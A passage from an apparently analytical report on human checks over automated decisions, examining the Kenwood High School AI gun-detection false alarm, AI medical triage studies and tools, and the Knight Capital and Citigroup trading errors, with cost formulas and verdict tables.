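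The district said that the inspector general's report affirmed its own account, but it accepted part of this criticism in practice by agreeing to adopt the report's recommendations. Ward (2026) reports in *AI technology identified teen's bag of Cool Ranch Doritos as gun* that after the students sued in November 2026, the district had no new comment and referred to its statement from the previous year.

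Allen's family objects to the lost text message, but Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also believes that racial bias played a part. He has asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and the teammates had been white. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because it responds to objects and does not consider race or gender. That reason does not establish the conclusion, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark skin or in poor light. Only a comparison of error rates would show whether Omnilert does. A finding about the software also does not answer Davis's question about the principal, which a single incident probably cannot settle.

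The harm lasted well beyond that evening. A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had made the arrest. Allen had also started waiting indoors after practice, telling WMAR-2 News that it did not feel safe to be outside "eating a bag of chips or drinking something".

### What makes a check count

The Kenwood reviewers could stop an alert on the official route to the police, which ran through their office, but they had no power over the principal's route. An assessor who looked only at the official procedure would have recorded a fast, independent check by three people who saw the original images, and would have passed it.

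So the assessor also has to list everyone who can act on an output and find out how each of them would learn that a reviewer has rejected it. Anyone who might not learn this in time could act on the rejected output. The safety office can easily test this by sending a false alert, canceling it, and asking all the recipients ten minutes later whether the alert is still active.

The default also determines what happens when a message is lost. At Kenwood, an alert stayed active unless the recipient read a second message, so losing that message left the alert active. With the opposite default, the principal would receive an alert marked as unverified, and it would lapse unless the reviewers confirmed it, so a lost confirmation would lead to inaction.

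Inaction is dangerous when the gun is real. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, and a lawsuit alleges that Omnilert was running but failed to identify the handgun. A school should not have a rule that lets a real alert expire without a response, but it can set different defaults for different actions. The principal can lock the doors on an unverified alert, since that is easy to undo, while armed police come only if the reviewers confirm the alert or somebody reports new evidence. When the reviewers confirm an alert, they should phone the police themselves and not rely on a text.

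### Redesigning the alert

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The inspector general also recommended training the district's executive staff and the police twice a year.

The first recommendation is the most valuable, because a principal who never receives an unverified alert cannot pass it on. But it would delay alerts to principals, who know their buildings and may be the closest person to a real gunman. The review at Kenwood took up to two minutes. If the district decides that this delay is too long, moving to the app won't be enough by itself. The app should also display the alert's current status on top of the image, where zooming can't hide it.

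Training is the weakest of the three. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before it switched the system on, but the inspector general could not verify this because the district could not produce attendance records. Even a well-trained principal can miss a message that is off the screen.

None of these changes would help if someone still called the police about a canceled alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law suggests automatically logging cancellations in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. This is the best proposal for a case like Kenwood, because any armed response has to go through dispatch. The dispatcher would need to search by place and time, since the caller may not mention that the report began with an AI alert. A search for recent alerts at Kenwood would take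 seconds, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report.

The group also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible when the caller's only evidence is the picture the reviewers have already rejected. But if a principal has seen a gun through a window, nobody should have to wait for the safety office.

### Whether anyone has tested the changes

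The district has mostly announced training. By late November 2025, it said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners and reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Administrators with concerns are to speak directly to one of two executive directors. Doing so might have prevented the Kenwood call if the director had answered the phone.

No later alert is publicly known to have tested these changes. The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Current Reports*, which covers August to November 2026, has no follow-up on Omnilert. A year without another reported incident is weak evidence that the changes work, because the old arrangement ran for about two years before it failed in this way.

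Other districts may be using the same arrangement. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school systems used AI to search video for weapons and that six were considering it. Its interim report says every alert needs human verification. Both the vendor's staff and the district's reviewers checked the Kenwood alert, so a school system could meet this standard and still send armed police to a canceled alert. The final report was due by December 1, 2026.

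### Verdict on Kenwood

| Condition | As the district ran it in October 2025 | If dispatchers can see cancellations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | Absent, with 17 minutes between the cancellation and the first officer's arrival | Absent |
| Lone operator | Absent, because the resource officer and the precinct could have questioned the report | Absent |
| Irreversibility | 5, if an officer shoots (3 for what happened) | 5 |
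| No independent second check | Present on the principal's route to the police | Absent, once drills confirm that cancellations arrive |
| Verdict | Change the setting first | Allow |

The officers had only seconds to judge whether Allen was reaching for a weapon, so someone had to stop the error before they arrived. The Kenwood alert left plenty of time for that, unlike live face alerts on a body camera, so this use does not have to be ruled out.

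The students are asking for much the same thing. Besides damages, they want a court order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Until drills show that the procedures work, the district could keep the cameras running and send alerts only to its trained reviewers.

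## Medical triage in hospitals and at home

A false alarm caused the harm at Kenwood, but in medicine a missed alarm is usually worse. Hospitals and advice lines use triage, or sorting patients by urgency, to decide who gets help first. A nurse who overrates a patient's urgency wastes a bed and makes other people wait, but one who underrates it may leave a dying person in the waiting room.

The gap between those two costs determines how cautious triage should be. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency, *L* the harm of missing one, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary hospital visit. Sending the patient to hospital does less expected harm than keeping them at home when

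*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as a wasted visit, patients should seek care whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 percent, even if they are 98 percent likely to be fine. Overall accuracy doesn't account for this difference in harm. If 2 percent of the people who ask for advice have an emergency, a tool that tells everyone to stay at home is 98 percent accurate but misses every emergency.

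### Alone with a chatbot

A person who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital is often alone. They supply all the information, judge the answer and act on it, perhaps while in pain or frightened. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, including advice on whether to seek urgent care, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). OpenAI says the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But advice on how soon to see a doctor is neither, so the disclaimer does little to discourage people from using the tool for triage.

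Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published the first independent test in *Nature Medicine* that February. They used 60 written cases from 21 specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The chatbot had to choose one of four answers, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. It answered 16 versions of each case, 960 in all, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. In emergency cases, the chatbot rated the urgency too low in 52 percent of its answers.

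That figure describes the product in its first weeks and comes from very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced it to 64 answers about two illnesses, 33 of which underrated the urgency. The illnesses were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The chatbot underrated asthma in 28 answers (88 percent) and ketoacidosis in 5 (16 percent). It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

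Doctors disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy said the chatbot noticed early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. The clinician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the case clearly needed an emergency department, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. That disagreement makes the 52 percent figure a weaker measure of error, but it doesn't make waiting the right advice. If competent doctors are split on whether a case is an emergency, the probability that it is one must be far above 1 percent.

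### Newer models and OpenAI's reply

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The results below are for the same four emergency descriptions (two for each illness) used to calculate the 52 percent figure.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
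| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The free-text answers look worse partly because of the scoring. A typical answer told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or if they could not take a reading. The scorers had to reduce that plan to a single letter, and usually chose the one for "see a doctor within 24–48 hours".

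The retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health has improved. The researchers could not use the product in Australia, and developers have since released successors to all six models. ChatGPT Health had underrated one of the four emergencies when they were presented without added pressure or obstacles, but four cases are too few to compare with the newer models' 17 percent. There seems to be no public retest of the product itself, so nobody outside OpenAI can state its current miss rate.

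OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for assessing a single message. The complaint is fair, because the test forbade clarifying questions. In the retest, 60 percent of the free-text answers made going to hospital conditional on something the patient had to check or watch for, and 37 percent asked a question.

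Such conditions give the patient a second chance to catch a mistake, as repeated observations do in a hospital. But at home the patient has to take the reading, and someone with ketoacidosis may become too drowsy to do it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want a test in which the chatbot can ask questions and receive scripted answers, which they call the most important missing experiment. OpenAI's defense is plausible but unproven until someone runs that test.

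A friend or relative could act as the second check, but may also make the error worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of each of the two emergencies without test results on two models. GPT-5.2 advised going to the emergency department every time. Claude Opus did so in only 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied most when the message included a remark playing down the illness. A relative who says "it's probably nothing" has then misled the patient and skewed the chatbot's answer, so that relative is hardly an independent reviewer if the patient later asks them whether the chatbot's advice sounds right.

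Similar problems arise in psychiatric emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's referrals to the 988 suicide hotline appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to harm themselves. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written cases. The chatbots rated an emergency too low 23 times, and stated high confidence every time. They stated high confidence in about 96 percent of all ratings, so a patient can't use stated confidence to tell which ratings are wrong.

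### What people do with the advice

Even a chatbot that recognizes the illness may not help its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

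When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 45 percent, doing no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and sometimes missed the chatbot's correct suggestions.

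The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the participants were not ill. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might well close part of the gap. But a test that gives the model a complete case description skips the step at which most of these people failed. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on this study and the ChatGPT Health test, Ranji argues that performance in real-world triage is what matters, and that human clinicians are still ahead there.

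Sometimes the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and whatever else a person would use if no clinician were available. Someone awake with chest pain at 3 a.m. may be choosing between a chatbot, a search engine and going back to bed. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots were about as useful as the search engine. Older symptom checkers, which ask a fixed series of questions, may do better than either. Xi (2026), in the medical news service *2 Minute Medicine*, summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues in which such a tool made patients less uncertain and helped them choose a suitable level of care. So a ban on health advice from chatbots could leave some people worse off.

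### "Seek care now" as the default

If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to wait, the patient may die, which is level 5 on the irreversibility scale, whereas an unnecessary trip to seek care takes an evening and some money, which is level 1 or 2. The natural remedy is a safe default of advising patients to seek care now unless the chatbot has enough information to rule out an emergency.

*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) indicates how often the default would apply. The study tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. Given only a user's basic details, main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users at a 5 percent error margin. The other half would need more questions. A 5 percent margin seems far too high when a mistake can be fatal,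 and a stricter one would leave more cases undecided.

If the chatbot sent all of those people to hospital, it would fill emergency departments with healthy people and delay care for the sick. It should ask more questions first, and default to hospital only if it is still unsure or the user stops answering. A call to a staffed nurse line could settle many of the remaining cases, and the patient would no longer be handling the problem alone.

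A default helps only if people follow it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 53 percent of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them probably didn't need to, or got help elsewhere. But if a tool recognizes 95 percent of real emergencies and only 47 percent of those patients go to an emergency department, 55 percent of real emergencies (1 − 0.95 × 0.47) still don't get there. Frequent false alarms would probably make patients less likely to comply, for the same reason that they wear down the operator of a face-recognition van.

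In the studies the review covers, tools rated the urgency of 2 to 17 percent of patients too low and 8 to 29 percent too high. None of the studies reported serious harm from the tools' advice. That is mildly reassuring, but studies with a few hundred patients would usually fail to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000. With 40 million users a day, even one dangerous answer per million users would mean 40 dangerous answers a day.

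### In an emergency department

After a hospital patient is first rated, a nurse sees them in person, a doctor examines them later, and staff can repeat their observations while they wait. Staff therefore have several chances to catch an error made at the front desk.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to predict whether the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. From these predictions it recommends a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and displays its reasons. The nurse makes the final decision.

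After the departments introduced the tool, nurses put 35.4 percent of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9 percent. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. They made statistical adjustments, but they compared the periods before and after its introduction, so other changes in the hospitals may still explain some of the gain. Some of the researchers work for the corporate group that makes the tool.

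Moving thousands of patients to a less urgent level could conceal missed emergencies, but the original study, by Andrew Taylor and colleagues, suggests that it did not. Nurses using the tool recognized a larger share of the patients who later died in the hospital or needed intensive care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025). The most urgent patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. But the study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it cannot show whether better sorting saved lives.

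The results also give indirect evidence on whether nurses were right to overrule the tool. Taylor and colleagues split the nurses by how often they agreed with it. Those who usually agreed did better than the tool would have done alone, while those who often disagreed did worse. A nurse's ratings differ from the tool's only where the nurse overrules it, so if the researchers scored the tool on the same patients, the first group's overrides must have helped on balance and the second group's must have done harm. Taylor and colleagues caution that the first group may have been better nurses, who knew when to disagree. A hospital would learn more by checking each override against what later happened to the patient.

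Staff tend to remember the overrides that went wrong. At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, a nurse overrode a rating from a triage tool called KATE, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The nurses were "definitely sold at that point", a hospital source told TechTarget. When a nurse is right to override the tool, nothing dramatic happens, so there is no such story to tell. A hospital that trains staff with cases like this one should also include cases where the tool was wrong.

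The nurse may also be a less independent check than the arrangement suggests. In six Mount Sinai emergency departments, triage nurses and a model each predicted which of 46,912 patients the hospital would admit. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), nurses identified 64.8 percent of the patients who were admitted and the model identified 70.8 percent. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 10 percent of admissions (0.352 × 0.292). But adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the result, which suggests that the nurses added little information that the model did not already have.

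Nurses are probably more useful for noticing that a patient is turning gray than for predicting who will be admitted. To keep the tool from influencing their judgment, a hospital can have nurses record their own rating before the screen shows the tool's. Either rating should be enough to raise a patient's priority, but a nurse should examine the patient again before it is lowered.

### AI as the second check

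At Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides first and an AI system then reviews the decision, which reverses the usual order. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others worked without it.

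AI Consult read the patient's record at set points in the visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The clinician had to view a red alert before continuing but could still reject the advice. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that using it throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

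As a second reviewer, the tool did not prevent about 84 percent of the diagnostic errors and 87 percent of the treatment errors, either because it missed them or because the clinician did not act on its warning. The clinics also had to coach staff and encourage them to use it. OpenAI helped to run the study. The physicians judged written records, so better note-taking could account for some of the improvement. Patients treated with and without the tool reported similar recoveries.

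Still, the arrangement is much safer than a chatbot at home. If AI Consult misses an error, the patient usually gets the care they would have had anyway. It can do harm only by leading a clinician to abandon a correct plan, or by making clinicians careless because they expect it to catch their mistakes. The trial in Pakistan, in which doctors read wrong advice, showed that the first danger is real. Penda can watch for it by reviewing visits in which a red alert changed the plan.

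### One clinician at night

Many remote clinics and night shifts have only one clinician, so they lack the later checks of a large emergency department. The patient may also be hours from a hospital, which leaves less time to catch an error. If treatment must begin within three hours and the ambulance takes two, the clinician has one hour to notice a wrong rating and decide to act.

The Penda order suits such a clinic better than showing the AI system's rating first. The clinician examines the patient and writes down a decision before looking at the system's rating. If the two disagree, the more urgent rating stands until the clinician has spoken to a doctor at another site. That doctor should hear the symptoms and vital signs before either rating.

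This rule catches more emergencies but sends more people on unnecessary journeys. Suppose the clinician and the tool each miss 30 percent of emergencies and each overrate the urgency of 10 percent of other patients. If their errors are independent, following the more urgent rating cuts missed emergencies to 9 percent but raises overrated cases to 19 percent. A needless trip is also more burdensome from a remote village. If it is five times as burdensome as a city visit, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent (5 / 104). A remote clinic could reasonably keep a patient overnight when the urgency is unclear and repeat the observations every hour instead of calling an ambulance at once.

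When the phone line fails, the clinic has no second person and should not let the tool lower the clinician's rating. The tool can still raise it, because a clinician working alone loses little by reading a warning. The Penda results come from a supported chain of city clinics, so a remote clinic should run its own drills before relying on a similar gain.

### Verdicts on triage

| Condition | Chatbot at home | Tool in a staffed emergency department | AI review after a clinician's decision | One clinician following a tool's first rating |
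| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | Present in a fast-moving illness | Mostly absent, because staff can reassess waiting patients | Absent in most primary care | Present when the hospital is far away |
| Lone operator | Present if nobody else is there | Absent | Absent if a colleague is on site | Present |
| Irreversibility | 5 for a wrong "wait", 1 or 2 for a wrong "go now" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
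| No independent second check | Present | Absent, if nurses rate patients before seeing the tool's rating | Absent, though the check is weak | Present unless a remote doctor is available |
| Verdict | Change the setting first, with a safe default | Allow | Allow | Change the setting first |

Organizations should rule out using the chatbot to tell a person with possible emergency symptoms to wait when no clinician has assessed them and the chatbot has not ruled out an emergency. A mistake can cause irreversible harm, and the patient may have neither the time nor the help to discover it. The chatbot can still explain a test result, help someone prepare for an appointment, or tell a person with chest pain to call an ambulance.

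A company should test the safe default separately before relying on it. Testers should play patients who leave out the decisive symptom, stop replying halfway through, or repeat a relative's reassurance. They should then count how often the chatbot tells them to wait.

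## Automated trading: Knight Capital and Citigroup

Automated trading gives people much less time to catch an error than triage does, but the harm is nearly always financial. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, made about 1,500 unwanted trades a second for 45 minutes. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London typed a number into the wrong box, and the bank's software began executing an order to sell $189 billion of European shares.

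Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, and Citigroup's spread a large order over the day. Both followed rules that programmers had written, so neither was AI in the modern sense. The cases are still evidence of how well an organization can catch a machine's errors, because staff had to notice that a fast program was doing something wrong and stop it, regardless of how it produced its output. A system that learns its own strategy would probably be harder to supervise, since its mistakes could look like part of that strategy.

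### Old code on one server

The fullest account of the Knight case is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function, which now had nothing to stop it. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1, and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to review the work.

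At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived. After the opening, the eighth server turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the program sending orders.

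Knight therefore had several days to catch the mistake before it could do harm, and another 89 minutes after the first email. A second technician comparing the eight servers would have been under no time pressure.

### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight eventually put its trading loss at $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*), an average of $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. If the loss had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $51 million by 9:35 and $289 million by 9:58. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) gives $289 million as Knight's entire revenue for the previous quarter.

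The early minutes probably cost Knight less than that. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012) found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it in the third. Volume peaked at 9:58.

Senior employees saw a large position building up when the market opened, and the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes", at about 9:35 according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot. But for most of the next 40 minutes, Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. This may have contributed to the surge in volume.

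The technicians could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the program, even without finding the fault, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do that. They also had reason to hesitate because Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other people can trade. Market makers must stay open unless there is a major error, according to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012). Disconnecting a healthy system would have cut off customers needlessly. Without a rule for when to disconnect, employees in that position will tend to wait until they are certain, and at Knight each minute of waiting cost about $10 million. According to the Journal's report, the exchange called several times before it decided to shut the firm off.

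An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. By the end, Knight had unwanted holdings of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Many accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which it would have passed within seconds. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The staff's monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

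Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders too. A high-reliability organization would have treated the smaller loss as a reason to check them all.

### A number in the wrong box

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Citigroup's London subsidiary a total of £61.6 million in 2024, partly over the May 2022 error. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the timeline almost minute by minute.

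The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 orders totaling $444 billion.

A price feed was down that morning, and the software used a price of minus one instead. The field where the trader checked the order's value therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

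A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the most useful of them, on the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the total "cannot be found" for lack of market data. The failed feed had misled the trader and also kept this warning from exposing the mistake. Because both checks depended on that feed, the second was much less independent than it appeared.

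The trader then clicked "OK" in one more box to confirm an order of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader did not have to answer within a second or two, so time pressure alone does not explain the miss, but familiarity with such warnings might. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that warnings of this kind appeared frequently. Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported that year that nobody monitored how often traders overrode soft blocks.

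Selling began at 8:56:40. Within five minutes an index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent. At 9:07 the trader looked at a different screen, saw a position of minus $800 million where there should have been a positive one, and went back to the order. After several attempts, the trader cancelled it at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about $100 million a minute, and the error cost the bank $48 million.

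Two teams should have stepped in sooner. The staff who monitored the bank's own orders were on leave and had handed their work to another desk at 8:48. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not escalate them. Its staff were busy answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and they searched the newswires for the cause even though it was visible on their own screens. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that orders had been suspended. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order and, when nobody replied, followed up four hours later.

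Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| Control | Value stopped | Value left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions once selling had begun | $163 billion | about $25 billion |

Together these controls stopped about 94 percent of the basket before anyone noticed the error. The software also sold slowly, because it was designed to spread the order over the day. This gave the trader time to cancel the order when less than 1 percent of the $189 billion had been sold.

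### Rules that require limits

Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but had not considered what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. A rule that requires the right controls offers limited protection if only the firm checks them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

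European rules are more detailed. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and the technical standard RTS 6 require firms to test trading systems before using them and to limit the price, value and number of orders. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time and have a kill function that cancels every unexecuted order at once. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. A kill function would have helped Citigroup's trader, who needed more than three minutes to cancel one order, but it cannot reverse completed sales.

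Testing has to cover the whole path of an order. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, so its tests could not show how a mistake in one would pass through the others. In an earlier incident, in May 2021, technicians switched off a redundant check, and a bug disabled the control against duplicate orders. Citigroup's software then sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The bank's risk staff missed it because the disabled control gave no warning. The stock exchange noticed, and Citigroup's technicians stopped the orders within 18 minutes, after the system had generated more than a million. The exchange was a good second check because it saw the orders arriving and did not rely on Citigroup's alarms.

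### Circuit breakers

Exchanges can also lengthen the time window with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast so that people can work out what is happening. US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, under rules described in Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*. Individual stocks may not trade more than 5 percent (for large companies) or 10 percent (for most others) away from recent prices, and a five-minute pause can follow. Those percentages double around the opening and the close, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

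Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they can miss a mistake that moves prices only moderately. Of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake, 37 moved by more than 10 percent while Knight dominated the trading in them. An earlier version of the single-stock breakers halted trading in some of these stocks, and Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said this helped to limit the damage (statement reprinted in CMS's *SEC* (2012)). But the losses in the other stocks kept growing. The European fall of just over 4 percent in 2022 would not have reached the lowest US threshold for a market-wide halt.

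### Trades that nobody could undo

Exchanges can reverse a mistaken trade by canceling it, but they seldom do. After the Knight incident, the New York Stock Exchange examined 140 stocks and canceled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Knight asked the SEC to release it from more of the trades, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, complained that "by any definition this was an error", according to Lincoln Daily News (2012).

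Joyce was right about that, but the rules for canceling trades depend on the price, not on whether somebody made a mistake. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, once a circuit breaker had tripped, an exchange would cancel a trade in a share worth up to $25 if its price was at least 10 percent away from the price that had tripped the breaker. The threshold was 5 percent for shares worth up to $50, and 3 percent for more expensive ones. The trades Knight could not undo were therefore mostly at fairly ordinary prices, in nearly all of the 154 stocks. Knight sold the unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount and survived only because a group of investors bought a large part of the company for about $1.50 a share.

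Schapiro defended the refusal by saying there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" of one firm. The argument is strong because every mistaken trade has someone on the other side who did nothing wrong and may already have sold the shares. Canceling the trade would move part of the loss to that person and give firms less reason to prevent errors.

Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, likewise saw no reason to cancel Citigroup's trades, according to ForexLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022). Investors who sold during those few minutes got a low price and had no obvious way to recover the difference. But when one of Nasdaq's own systems failed in July 2025, its Nordic exchanges canceled every share trade made after 17:00:08, as Markets Media's *Nasdaq Nordic Cancels Equity, ETP & Equity Derivatives Trades* (2025) reported. A trading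 firm should therefore assume that an exchange will not cancel trades the firm makes by mistake.

### Recent reviews, and AI

In 2025, the FCA examined ten trading firms' compliance with RTS 6 and found some of the faults that had hurt Knight and Citigroup. According to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, it was unclear at some firms who was responsible for trading controls. Some had patchy test records, too few people monitoring trades, or compliance staff with limited technical knowledge. Limited technical knowledge will matter more as firms adopt AI, because compliance staff are supposed to question the people who build the models.

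Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reports that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 as a follow-up to the 2022 crash. ESMA (2026) drew on that review in guidance for national regulators published in February 2026. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but in the guidance ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their trading algorithms in their annual self-assessments. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that the guidance is not binding. A yearly self-assessment is also a weak safeguard for AI, since Knight's own reviews never covered the program that failed.

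JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that trading with human intervention still counts as algorithmic if a computer decides any aspect of the order other than where to send it, so a firm cannot avoid the EU's algorithmic trading rules by adding a human. This is sensible, because a person approved Citigroup's $196 billion order.

### Whether a hard limit can replace a person

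A hard limit can replace a person who is too slow if the error shows up in a number that a computer can check immediately. In the formula for expected harm, the limit mainly reduces *H*, the harm from a missed error, because mistakes below the limit still go through.

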